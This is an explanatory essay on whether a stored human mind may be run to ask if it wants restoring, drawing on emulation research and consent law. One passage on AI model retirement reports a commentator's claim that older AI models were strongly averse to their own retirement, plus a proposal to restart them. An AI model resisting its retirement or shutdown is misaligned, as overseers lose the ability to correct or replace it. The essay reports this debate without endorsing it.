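# Asking a stored mind whether it wants to be restored: the restore-to-ask paradox

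## Why asking a stored mind is itself a problem

The restore-to-ask paradox is a consent problem in the ethics of brain emulation, the proposed technique of reproducing a brain's workings in a computer. If people could store a mind as a digital file and run it again later, finding out whether a person wanted to be restored might mean restoring them first, which they could have refused if asked beforehand.

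Suppose a charitable trust holds the stored mind of a woman named Marta, who died of cancer at sixty-one. A laboratory scanned her brain at her request. Her contract covers the scan and the storage, but she left the page about revival blank, and nobody who knew her remembers her talking about it. Forty years later, the trust acquires the equipment to run her file. Marta paid for storage, which suggests that she wanted to keep the option open, but the trust doesn't know whether she had decided to use it and can't simply ask her.

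The trust is the custodian, which means it holds the file and decides whether anyone runs it. The file is a stored mind, a complete digital record of a person's mind that is not running. While it sits on a disk, Marta has no experiences, so she is not waiting for anything. The file records a snapshot, the state of her mind at the moment of the scan. A run is any execution of the file, whole or partial, for however short a time. Restoration is a run in which Marta resumes a life with no planned end. A consultation run is a brief run of the whole mind, only to ask whether she wants restoration. Every run from the same snapshot starts with the same Marta, who remembers nothing of any earlier run, so if a custodian asked her in two separate runs, the question would be new to her both times.

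The file also has to be the right kind of record. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs but may not reproduce what caused them. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may sound just like the diarist. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Asking Marta's file whether she wants to be restored raises the same problem, because she never wrote down an answer. If the trust's file were only a simulation of her, it might produce a fluent reply that had little to do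 with what she wanted.

Nobody can make a stored human mind yet. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell and spike by spike. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Work on flies is much further along. In September 2026 Google Research, the Janelia research campus and their collaborators published a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A map is not a running mind, but Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed in March that the company Eon Systems had produced a running fly mind. Eon Systems' own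 *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists learning, plasticity and internal state among the things largely missing from its model. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds a test that matters for Marta: a model that lacks an individual's memories or synaptic weights is a generic model, not an upload. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford announced in November fails this test because the team will train one model on imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes simulation of the human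 brain as "likely a few decades away".

The paradox also depends on somebody experiencing the run. If running Marta's file produced behaviour but no experience, the trust could query it much as it queries a database. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was 90 percent that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle. The experts rated brain simulations the type most likely to support it. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously. There may also be no way to check whether a run is conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, an MIT neuroscientist interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, accepts that a detailed enough simulation could be conscious, but thinks no theory of consciousness is good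 enough yet to make any measurement of it trustworthy. A custodian who can't check can't assume that a run is harmless on the grounds that nobody experiences it.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. A custodian may restore a stored mind only with that person's present consent.
2. The person can consent only if someone asks.
3. Someone can ask only by running the file.
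4. To run the file is to restore the person.

"Present" consent is consent that the stored person gives now, rather than something she said before storage or something another person says for her. It is reasonable to want present consent because Marta would be agreeing to life in a particular year, with some of her family dead and perhaps without a body, and she knew none of this when the laboratory scanned her.

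The premise about asking depends on what counts as consent. Medical ethics and medical law usually count consent as valid when a person with decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a choice and to express it) has received and understood the relevant information and agreed without coercion or manipulation. The patient can normally also change her mind. A file on a disk can do none of this. Marta's snapshot may well contain whatever in her brain would have made her say yes, but a disposition to agree is not agreement, just as a patient's trust in her surgeon is not consent to an operation. To consent, Marta would have to be told what is being offered and agree to it.

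Consent must come before the thing it permits. If Marta can consent only while she is running, and running her is restoring her, then she can consent to being restored only if she has already been restored. She therefore cannot consent to the first restoration, so it is never permissible, and without a first there can be no second. This holds whatever Marta would have said, so a rule meant to give her the final decision prevents her from making it.

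This isn't strictly a contradiction. A custodian could accept the conclusion and never restore any file that lacks instructions. The people who would have said yes would lose out under that policy without ever finding out.

### Where the ways out attack it

Most ways out of the paradox reject the requirement for present consent. A custodian can rely on the person's earlier decision by following a directive, which is a set of instructions they left before storage. A custodian can also appoint a guardian to decide for the person, perhaps with the duty of substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have decided. A proxy model, a separate model of Marta built from her letters and records, might predict her answer with some accuracy, but the prediction is only evidence of what she would say, so a custodian who acts on it still lacks her consent. The legal principle of necessity,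 which can justify treating an unconscious patient, also does without present consent, as does any rule for choosing once the evidence has run out.

Reading the file without running it is harder to classify. Suppose Marta's snapshot contains a settled wish about revival, and a technician could decode it without asking her. The account of consent above counts against treating that wish as consent, however certain the technician may be, because she formed it without any knowledge of the offer. Decoding seems closer to the proxy model, as a way of getting good evidence of her wishes.

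The premise that asking requires a run is hard to dispute if "run" covers any execution of the file. Even if a good enough proxy model were Marta, so that a custodian could ask her without touching the file, running the model would be running Marta, and the same objection would apply.

The remaining claim, that running a stored mind is restoring it, is the weakest of the four. Restoration means a life with no planned end, but a consultation run is planned to end. A partial run, which leaves out or weakens functions such as emotion, memory or self-awareness, may never make Marta awake in the ordinary sense. A custodian who uses either kind of run hasn't restored anybody, and so hasn't yet done what, according to the argument, requires consent. Whether this clears the custodian of wrongdoing depends on what exactly Marta would have minded.

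### What a person might be refusing

Consider first the reasons people actually give for not wanting to exist as software. Lienkaemper told the McGovern Institute that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that as thoughts on a computer she wouldn't be alive in a meaningful sense. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff wondered what would give such a life satisfaction or purpose, and how the virtual mind could escape virtual versions of suffering and death. These are serious reasons against a life as software. They don't obviously tell against ten minutes of it. A person who holds them has an objection to living on: she doesn't want to resume a life, and a short run need not offend her. For her the four-premise argument fails, because a custodian can run her, hear her say no, and stop. (Stopping her raises a difficulty of its own, since by then there is someone to stop.)

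Other people would accept on conditions. Marta might say yes if she can have a body, if her husband is there too, or if she can end the run herself whenever she likes. In that case, a run is close to the best thing a custodian could do for her, because the terms depend on facts about the present and she may want to negotiate them, which nobody else could do nearly as well for her.

An objection to running, by contrast, is a wish not to be run at all, even for a moment. Someone might object because she believes her life ended when she died and should stay ended. She might dread waking inside a machine whose owner controls everything she sees and can copy her or search through her memories. Or she might doubt that the first few seconds would go well. Promising her a short run would not address any of these reasons.

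For this person the argument needs only a small change. If the opening premise forbids a custodian to *run* a stored mind without present consent, the argument no longer needs the claim that running is restoring. She can consent only if someone asks her, and someone can ask her only by running her, so no first run is ever permissible. Making the run shorter or gentler doesn't avoid this conclusion. A partial run avoids it only if what runs is so reduced that running it no longer counts as running *her*, and the more reduced it is, the less its answer can count as hers.

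So the paradox has its full force only for someone who objects to being run. The trust doesn't know whether Marta did. She could have left the same blank page whether she dreaded being woken, merely didn't want a second life, or would have come back for the right body, and the obvious way to find out is to wake her. The paradox therefore remains a risk even with people who don't object to being run, because whoever wakes them may not know that beforehand. How much weight the risk deserves depends on how common the objection is and how badly a brief unwanted run would wrong someone who holds it. Reasonable people could disagree widely about both.

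### Rothblatt's catch-22

Martine Rothblatt, a biotechnology executive and futurist, took up the same problem from the developer's side in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* (2011), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. She writes about "mindclones", which are conscious software versions of people. A developer makes one by running special software on a "mindfile", a store of digital material about the person. A mindfile can be far less complete than a stored mind, and in October 2026 *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) still listed mindclones as "Available in unconscious formats". But the puzzle about consent is the same. Rothblatt asks how anyone could ethically test mindclone software when the resulting mindclone has not agreed to take part. She ends by calling the question "how does a consciousness consent to its own creation" a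 seeming "catch-22", a rule that blocks the only way of satisfying it. She thinks it can be solved and offers more than one solution.

One is that a guardian can consent. Parents may agree to experimental treatment for a newborn, provided they have the child's interests at heart and are not mainly concerned with the success of the experiment. A research ethics board could do the same for a mindclone, Rothblatt argues, or a qualified psychiatrist or attorney could. (She would also have developers switch consciousness on in small stages, with fresh approval as they go, which reduces the danger without supplying the missing consent.)

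Her other solution is for the biological original to consent. She thinks a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's request to activate the mindfile is already the mindclone's consent. She compares this to plastic surgery, where the patient consents before the operation changes her and nobody thinks the changed woman should have consented separately. People who donate their mindfiles to research could likewise consent in advance, if researchers have explained the risks as well as they can.

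Both solutions deny one of the four premises, that the consent has to be present consent. The appeal to the original is the stronger solution where it applies, because it rests on the word of the person at stake. It doesn't apply to Marta, who asked only for storage. If the mindclone is the original, then the original's refusal also binds the custodian as firmly as a request would. The appeal depends heavily on that identity claim, which is much disputed. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) counts personal identity and the "copy problem" among the key issues for brain emulation, and holds that philosophical presuppositions shape how people approach them. If the woman who wakes up is only a copy of Marta, then Marta's signature doesn't count as her consent, and the custodian is back to making somebody new.

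Rothblatt also expects the first mindclones to be developed without much formal protection, because regulators will see "just code" until a conscious one has made its case in public. She grants that developers may inadvertently create some tortured minds. If anything, this gives someone who objects to running a stored mind another reason to object, rather than showing that such runs would be permissible.

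The guardian answer has a different weakness, which comes from the comparison with newborns. Rothblatt remarks that nobody has a right to decide whether to be born, since nobody exists beforehand to decide. That seems right about a baby, and also about what she calls a "beman", a conscious software being copied from nobody. Such a being has no wishes before it exists, so a guardian who looks only to its interests overrides nothing. But Marta existed for sixty-one years. If we think about her wishes as we do about wills and funerals, they still have some claim on other people after her death, and a guardian who asked only what would be good for her would be treating a grown woman as an infant. When adults lose the capacity to decide, doctors and courts in many places ask what the patient would have wanted.

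Marta may never have thought about revival, and there may be no view behind the blank page. Even then, a guardian would have plenty of evidence about her values, such as whether she was religious. She may also have sat with her dying parents, argued with a sister about life support, and said what she thought of people who wanted to live forever. There is no such evidence about a child who has not been born.

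## Looking for an answer the person already gave

Before the trust infers Marta's wishes from her values, it should check whether she told anyone what she wanted. The page in her contract is blank, but she may have written to a solicitor, discussed revival with the technician who prepared her for the scan, or emailed a cousin. Some of what the trust finds will seem to answer the question but won't. If Marta signed a hospital form refusing resuscitation, she was refusing treatment for a dying body, and she may have paid for storage in the same week.

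The trust needs answers to two different questions: "May I be restored?" (the restoration question) and "May I be woken to be asked?" (the waking question). Most people who leave a directive will probably answer only the restoration question, since the waking question hardly occurs to anyone who hasn't come across the paradox. Someone who answers both can do so in four ways:

| May I be restored? | May I be woken to be asked? | What the custodian may do |
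|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Restore her, or wake her first to check that she still agrees |
| Yes | No | Restore her, but not wake her for an interview |
| No | Yes | Wake her to ask, and restore her only if she changes her answer |
| No | No | Nothing that involves running the file |

Someone can reasonably consent to being restored but refuse to be woken just to be asked about it. She may want to live again but dread waking in a machine, answering a stranger's questions and perhaps being switched off because she hesitated. If the custodian doubts that her consent still applies, for example because no bodies are available yet, he has to settle the doubt without running her mind.

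A person who refuses restoration but agrees to be woken objects to living on but not to being run, so waking her to ask poses little problem for the custodian. However, she would not remember earlier runs, so a custodian who wanted a yes could keep waking her and rewording the question until she agreed. Permission to ask should therefore limit how many times she can be woken.

A clause that settles the waking question can be short:

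> Whatever I have said elsewhere about restoration, my custodian may run my stored mind once, for no more than one hour, only to explain the circumstances to me and ask whether I want to be restored. Unless I clearly say yes, my custodian must end the run and not run me again.

Someone with an objection to running would write the opposite:

> My custodian must not run my stored mind for any length of time, even to ask whether I want to be restored or to check that I meant this.

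If Marta had signed the permissive version before her scan, she would wake remembering it and could guess what was going on. If she had signed it after a scan that left her alive, the snapshot would hold no memory of it, so the custodian would have to keep the clause with the file and show it to her.

If a person said she wanted to be restored but never said whether she could be woken to be asked, the omission matters little. If the custodian wakes her to check, the run either continues as the restoration she asked for or ends at her own request. The omission matters much more if she refused restoration, because "I don't want to come back" could mean that she objected to living on or that she objected to being run at all. Her reasons, if she gave them, may show which she meant. If she said nothing on either question, as seems to be the case with Marta, the search has produced no answer and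 the custodian needs some other basis for deciding.

### Waking someone to confirm a refusal

Suppose instead that the trust finds a letter in which Marta forbade anyone to run her file for any reason. The letter is forty years old, and a conscientious trustee might well want to confirm it with her, but that would require running the file. If a refusal counted only once the person had confirmed it, nobody could refuse to be run.

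Courts have heard much the same argument about blood transfusions. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) began with a road accident in 1979. Georgette Malette arrived at the hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. David Shulman, the family doctor on emergency duty, started her on intravenous fluids. A nurse then found a card in her purse, written in French and signed, but undated and unwitnessed. In it, Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, asked for no blood "under any circumstances", stated that she fully realised what this implied, and named the non-blood fluids she would accept.

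Shulman knew about the card, but when Malette's blood pressure fell sharply, he decided that she needed blood to live and gave the transfusions himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived, objected strongly and signed a document prohibiting any more, but he refused to stop. Malette made a very good recovery and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith, and that his treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". The judge nevertheless awarded her 20,000 dollars for battery, which is touching someone without consent or other legal authority. The appeal judges upheld the finding and the sum.

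Shulman's main argument on appeal was that her refusal was not informed. He argued that a patient who refuses necessary treatment is entitled to hear the risks from a doctor, and that since nobody could advise her while she was unconscious, he was free to treat her like any other emergency patient. On his view of her condition, only a transfusion could make her well enough to be asked about one. The Ontario Court of Appeal did not decide whether the law generally requires a refusal to be informed. It held that the lack of an opportunity to advise her could not cancel instructions she had written for a situation in which she could not be advised.

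He also doubted that the card was current. Malette might have left her faith, signed under pressure from her family, or forgotten that the card was in her purse. The judges dismissed these possibilities as speculation because nobody had evidence for them, and they took her carrying the card as a sign that she still meant it. Shulman could have proceeded as in an ordinary emergency if there had been evidence that the card no longer expressed her wishes, but without it the emergency rule gave him no authority to act against her known wishes.

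Marta's letter is stronger than Malette's card on one of these points and weaker on the other. Malette could have changed her mind on any day between signing the card and the crash, but Marta could have changed hers only between writing the letter and the scan, because a stored file doesn't think. The world has changed in the forty years since the scan and she hasn't, though she might think differently if someone told her about it. The letter is weaker on information. The judges stressed that Malette had refused a single procedure that ordinary people know about and understand. No human being has yet been a running file, so Marta can't have known much about what she was turning down.

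How much her ignorance weakens the refusal depends on why she refused. If she believed that her life should end when she died, better engineering would not have changed her reason. If she feared pain in a crude early emulation, she might have changed her mind on learning that runs had become painless. But a trustee can't tell her that without running her, and she ruled out any run. So a clear refusal of every run, with no evidence against it, forbids a run to confirm it. A refusal of restoration alone doesn't rule out every run, so a custodian who has nothing else still doesn't know whether to wake her to ask.

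*Malette v. Shulman* (Siebrasse, 1989), a law-journal comment on the trial judgment, compares the Ontario case with *In re Estate of Dorone*, in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took a different view of similar facts. The Pennsylvania court required a "fully conscious contemporaneous decision" before a refusal could outweigh medical necessity. Applied to stored minds, that rule would defeat every refusal of a run, because a custodian could get a conscious refusal only from someone already running. Siebrasse thinks the rule is too broad, since it would let a doctor proceed even when nobody could reasonably doubt what the patient wanted, but he prefers its result. He argues that a doctor who has no time to reflect while a patient is dying may have reasonable doubts, even if a judge with plenty of time can find no rational basis for them in the evidence. He adds that judges ordered transfusions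 in eleven of at least sixteen reported American cases where patients had consciously refused blood at the time.

This is a fair defence of Shulman, but it would do little for the trust, which has had forty years to reflect. Another of Siebrasse's objections applies better here. Malette would probably have died without the blood, so he thought it absurd that the court had in effect declared her 20,000 dollars worse off than if she were dead. A custodian who had woken Marta against her letter could similarly argue that the alternative was no experience at all. The court's answer in *Malette* was that battery law protects a person's control over her own body, and that a doctor who overrides it is liable even if she benefits. Someone who accepts that answer for a blood transfusion has some reason to accept it for running a mind, which is a greater intrusion.

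### A refusal that did not cover the emergency

The Independent's *Law Report* (1992) describes an English case, *Re T*, in which the judges allowed doctors to give blood to a woman who had signed a refusal. Miss T's mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T, who grew up with her, had never joined the faith and had moved in with her grandmother at seventeen. In July 1992, when she was thirty-four weeks pregnant, she was in a road accident and developed pneumonia, for which the hospital gave her antibiotics and a strong painkiller. She went into labour and needed a Caesarean. After some time alone with her mother, she told staff that she didn't want a transfusion. They replied that they could use other fluids and that a Caesarean seldom required blood, and she signed the refusal. The baby was stillborn. Miss T then became unconscious, and her father and the baby's father asked the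 court whether doctors could lawfully transfuse her.

The trial judge thought she had been capable of deciding but that her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed, so the hospital could give her blood if that was in her best interests. The Court of Appeal agreed. According to The Independent, Lord Donaldson, who led the court, held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are rational, irrational, unknown or non-existent. But he said doctors should ask whether shock, pain or drugs had affected her capacity, whether somebody else's influence had overridden her will, and whether she had meant the decision to apply in the changed situation or had based it on a false assumption.

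These questions matter for a directive about a stored mind. Marta was dying of cancer and may have been on strong painkillers when she signed her paperwork. A company that earns a yearly storage fee has a financial interest in what its customers write. A person who refuses revival because a salesman told her it would mean being a voice in a box has not clearly refused revival with a body.

But anyone who writes a directive today is writing about technology that doesn't exist, so a custodian can always point to something she failed to foresee. If every surprise released him from her refusal, *Re T* would undo most of what *Malette* protects. The facts of the two cases suggest a narrower reading. Malette wrote "under any circumstances" and gave a religious reason that didn't depend on the medical odds. Miss T answered a question about one operation after staff had told her she probably wouldn't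 need blood. So the custodian should ask whether the surprise removes the reason the person gave, and people who leave directives would do well to write their reasons down. If the reason no longer applies, the refusal no longer binds him, but it doesn't become permission to restore her.

### Asking while the person can still answer

Much of this trouble would go away if somebody had asked Marta both questions shortly before the scan. Imbus and Zawacki's *Autonomy for Burned Patients When Survival Is Unprecedented* (1977) offers a medical precedent for asking at the last possible moment. Some patients arrived at the Los Angeles burn centre where the two worked with injuries that nobody was known to have survived. Such patients are often lucid only for the first few hours. Staff used those hours to tell them the truth and ask what they wanted.

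Time's *Giving burn patients the say* describes a woman with severe burns over 95 percent of her body who asked whether she was going to die. The doctor replied that he couldn't predict the future but that survival in cases like hers was unprecedented. He offered her a maximum effort with life-prolonging machines, or ordinary care, which was mainly painkillers and fluids. She chose ordinary care and died within hours. Imbus and Zawacki reported 24 cases over two years. The choice was ordinary care in 21 and full treatment in three. Even with prospects this bad, a doctor who assumed the choice would always be ordinary care would have been wrong in one case in eight.

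Not everyone accepted that these patients could decide. According to a 1978 consensus statement from the US National Institutes of Health, physical or emotional shock prevents burn victims from contributing to early decisions. Lord Donaldson's question about capacity applies fully to them, and it would also apply to anyone who first hears about mind storage on a cancer ward. Asking people more than once, starting before the crisis, would help.

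An answer can also go out of date even when the patient was lucid and the doctor truthful. *Harborview Burns*, a review of a Seattle burn centre's records from 1974 to 2009, uses a score that adds a patient's age to the percentage of the body burned, plus 17 points for smoke inhalation. People between sixteen and forty-five have survived scores of around 150. A thirty-year-old with burns over 95 percent of her body and smoke inhalation scores 142, so a doctor could no longer tell her that survival was unprecedented. A burn patient's answer has to last for hours or days, but Marta's would have had to last forty years, so whoever asks has good reason to record what they told her as well as what she replied.

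AI models now get the closest thing to a routine interview before storage. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it has about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a retiring model, both of which Anthropic then did.

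The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model described itself in its interview as "at peace" with retirement and expressed an interest in continuing to share its "musings". Staff suggested a blog, the model agreed, and they arranged to post its weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users. The company remains uncertain whether its models have moral status, and warns that an interview's context and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

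Asking raises no paradox here, because a model near retirement is already running for its users, and an interview adds one more run to a great many. Running the model after retirement is a separate question. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as of early December 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November and Claude Opus 4.5 as due to retire on 22 January. It also says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but neither of the company's accounts of the interviews mentions asking a model whether it would agree to that. Opus 3's wish to go on writing comes closest to an answer, since it could write only if somebody ran it, but the wish covers one activity at one time. Sonnet 3.6 expressed neutrality about retirement, which doesn't count as a yes or a no.

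Outsiders disagree about what such interviews are worth. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. She reports much less aversion in newer ones, and suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If she is right, a calm answer may reflect how the company has shaped the model more than what the model wants, which is close to the worry about Miss T and her mother. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, an online discussion of the policy, proposed occasionally restarting old models to satisfy their wish to continue. This treats an aversion to stopping as consent to being restarted, though a person could easily have that aversion without giving consent. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, denies that AI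 systems have any preferences of their own, in which case the interviews record no preferences that anyone needs to respect.

Anthropic keeps the interview transcripts alongside the weights, and a custodian of human minds would need to do the same. An interview does not change a model's weights, so a copy started from them later will not remember what it said. Marta's file would also lack her answer if the laboratory had scanned her before asking.

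## Whether anything must be done before an answer can be had

If the trust finds no directive, letter or interview record, it can still put the decision off, since a stored Marta isn't waiting for anything. So before anyone tries to work out what she would say, the trust should check whether anything has to be done before it can get an answer. Hospitals face this question whenever an ambulance brings in someone unconscious, and judges and regulators have had more than a century to work out rules for it. Those rules concern living patients, and a court might not extend them to a stored mind, but they are the most developed account of when one adult may do something serious to another without asking.

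### The American emergency exception

American doctors may treat a patient without consent if she can't decide for herself, she faces death or serious lasting harm, there is no time to get her consent, they know of no refusal, and nobody with authority to decide for her is available. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, part of a 1993 guide for physicians on Louisiana State University's public health law site, sets a strict condition about harm, that the treatment must be necessary to save the patient's life or prevent permanent disability. Another LSU Law guide notes that states differ on this. The narrowest definition requires a threat to "life or limb", but many states also count a threat of serious permanent injury. Loma Linda University's hospital policy allows staff to go ahead if they reasonably believe that a procedure should happen immediately and that there is too little time to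 get consent from the patient or anyone authorised to give it.

The exception rests on the claim that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care merely because she was too badly hurt to agree to it. Judges therefore treat an unconscious patient as if she had agreed, which American lawyers call implied consent. This presumption does not hold if the doctors know that she refused. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal also cannot wait for the patient to pass out and then treat her. LSU Law describes doing so as battery.

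Marta's file meets the condition about incapacity, and the trust knows of no refusal. The exception usually fails on the conditions about harm and time. A secure file doesn't deteriorate, and if the trust keeps several copies and checks them against one another, it could run exactly the same Marta in forty years as it could today. If her younger brother is ninety, waiting another ten years will probably mean she never sees him again, which would be a real loss if she would have said yes to being restored. But that isn't death or disability, and a hospital couldn't use the exception to spare an unconscious patient a similar loss.

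The condition about surrogates is also a problem. According to LSU Law, the main abuse of the exception is using it on chronically ill patients who can't consent and who should have a legal guardian. Marta, who has been silent for forty years, is much more like these patients than like a crash victim. Under the American rules, the trust should ask a court to appoint someone to decide for her.

A custodian might reply that he only wants to find out whether he should treat Marta. This has some legal support. LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993), in which a very drunk patient arrived after a car accident. The physician decided on a peritoneal lavage, a washing out of the abdomen to look for internal bleeding. The patient became belligerent and tried to leave, so staff restrained and sedated the patient and did the procedure.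 The Rhode Island Supreme Court found this a proper use of the exception, which therefore covers procedures for finding out whether someone needs care. A consultation run could look like the same sort of diagnostic test. But the physician in *Miller* had reason to fear an injury that could kill the patient before the alcohol wore off. A secure file faces no such danger, and the run would test what Marta wants rather than what is wrong with her.

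### Whether implied consent is consent

If implied consent were a real form of consent, it would easily resolve the paradox. The trust could run Marta's stored mind on the grounds that, as a reasonable woman, she had implicitly agreed to it.

One objection to the idea of implied consent is that an unconscious crash victim hasn't agreed to anything. Her doctors guess what she would want, nearly always correctly, and lawyers call the guess consent. Siebrasse's comment on the *Malette* trial quotes *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a Nova Scotia case in which the chief justice preferred to put consent "altogether out of the case" in a great emergency "instead of resorting to a fiction". Siebrasse reads the authorities as generally treating consent in an emergency as unnecessary rather than implied.

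The best defence of implied consent is that silence can amount to agreement when people know how others will take it. Marta's contract did not say that the trust would wake any customer who left the revival page blank. If it had said so prominently, her blank page would be decent evidence that she agreed. Even a published default can mislead, because people miss it. *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research* (Mahon, Hays and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 145 studies from 26 countries. In two of them, a way to opt out of emergency research had been advertised beforehand. Participants were often unaware of it, and some would have opted out if they had known.

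Without a default of that kind, a custodian can only guess what the stored person would want. Emergency room doctors can guess well because nearly everyone who is bleeding to death wants the bleeding to stop. Nobody has similar experience with stored people, and a reasonable person could easily refuse restoration. Marta paid for storage, which makes it more likely that she would say yes, but paying for storage didn't give anyone permission to restore her. A custodian who acts without asking her therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on her consent.

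### Lord Goff and the absent owner

In the House of Lords case *F v West Berkshire Health Authority* (1989), usually known as *Re F*, Lord Goff tried to work out from first principles when anyone may treat an adult who can't consent. F was thirty-six, had lived in a mental hospital since she was fourteen, and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient. Nobody in the appeal disputed that she couldn't cope with a pregnancy or that sterilisation was in her best interests. But she couldn't consent to it, and English courts no longer had the power to consent on an adult's behalf.

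One extreme argument in her case was that, without such a power, nobody could lawfully treat her at all. Lord Goff pointed out that this would also outlaw care for people left unable to speak by an accident or a stroke. He declined to rely on implied consent, which lawyers had long used to explain why jostling someone in a crowded street isn't battery, because he thought it "artificial" even there. He relied instead on necessity, the principle that can make an otherwise unlawful act lawful.

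The older cases involved property. People acted from public necessity when they destroyed houses in 1666 to stop the Great Fire of London from spreading. A man acts from private necessity when he enters his neighbour's land to stop a fire from reaching his own. Lord Goff thought F's case belonged with acts done to help another person without her consent, such as dragging a stranger out of the path of a car.

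Such help often comes in an emergency, but Lord Goff denied that it has to. His main example was the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, which let a person step in and manage the affairs of an owner who was away from home for a long time. The long absence justified this more than any crisis did. English judges had similarly let a ship's master in a distant port act for an owner he couldn't reach. A stroke patient may need someone to wash and dress him for years, and it would be odd to call that a permanent emergency. So Lord Goff concluded, "The principle is one of necessity, not of emergency." Lytvynenko et al., in *Negotiorum Gestio*, analyse the medical emergency exception through the same Roman doctrine, though they found no uniform answer in legal doctrine about what gives physicians the right to treat.

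Under his test, it must be necessary to act when it is "not practicable to communicate with the assisted person", and the helper must do what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests. The helper may not go against the person's known wishes, to the extent that the person can form them rationally, or step in if someone more appropriate is available and willing.

How much the helper may do depends on how long the silence will last. A surgeon whose patient will soon wake should do no more than she reasonably needs before then, because he can ask her about the rest. If she will never be able to consent, Lord Goff saw "no point in waiting", and the doctor must simply act in her best interests. The House of Lords declared that F's doctors could lawfully sterilise her. Because the operation was so serious and probably irreversible, Lord Goff wanted doctors in such cases to seek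 a court's opinion first, at a hearing where somebody independent represented the patient. (The Mental Capacity Act 2005 now governs most of these decisions in England and Wales.)

Much of a custodian's ordinary work fits the Roman example well. While Marta is away, the trust pays the electricity bill, moves her file when the building floods and contests a lawsuit over who owns it. The trust can't ask her about any of this, but it acts for her benefit and never needs to run her. Running her is more like bringing the owner home, and looking after a Roman's farm did not give a neighbour the right to fetch him back.

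Her best interests are hard to judge while she is in storage. Lord Brandon, in the same case, said treatment was in a patient's best interests only if it was meant to save her life, improve her health or stop it getting worse. A stored mind has no health to lose. Restoration might count as saving Marta's life, if the woman who woke would be Marta, but the trust could save it just as well next year. Lord Goff's idea of a hearing with an independent representative would help here. He mentioned a fear in America that those responsible for mental patients might have them sterilised for administrative convenience. Marta can't complain while she is stored, and a trust could have similar motives, such as wanting to try out its new equipment.

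### Whether running her counts as communicating

The phrase "not practicable to communicate" is hard to apply to someone who can speak only if somebody runs her. Lord Goff remarked that modern communications had overcome the difficulty a ship's master once had in reaching the ship's owner. For forty years the trust had a similar difficulty in reaching Marta, because it lacked the equipment to run her. It now has that equipment, and she could be answering questions within minutes.

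If the trust may run her to ask what she wants, then it can communicate with her, and it can't use necessity to restore her without asking. But whether it may run her is in dispute. If it may not, communication isn't practicable and her silence is permanent. Lord Goff's rule for permanent incapacity then seems to apply, so a trust that thought restoration would be good for her could go ahead without asking. A custodian with more scruples about waking her for ten minutes to ask would therefore be freer to restore her permanently.

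Testing each act separately avoids that absurd result. A custodian who may carry out a consultation run can't call communication impracticable and skip to restoration. If he thinks a consultation run is forbidden because Marta might object to any run, then restoration, a far longer run, is forbidden for the same reason. Either way, her silence doesn't authorise him to restore her unasked. He has no way of asking her permission for the consultation run itself, so that run meets the condition about communication, but he still has to show a necessity to act.

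Someone who wants to restore a stored mind usually can't point to a need as urgent as that of Lord Goff's stroke patient, who must be washed and fed today whether or not he will ever speak again. That need justifies the nurse's care. If a patient will never be able to answer, there is less reason to wait, but that alone is not a reason to act. A stored mind needs somebody to look after the storage and little else. Even if Marta would have wanted her life back, waiting mostly postpones that life rather than shortening it, since she could live as long if restored later as if restored now.

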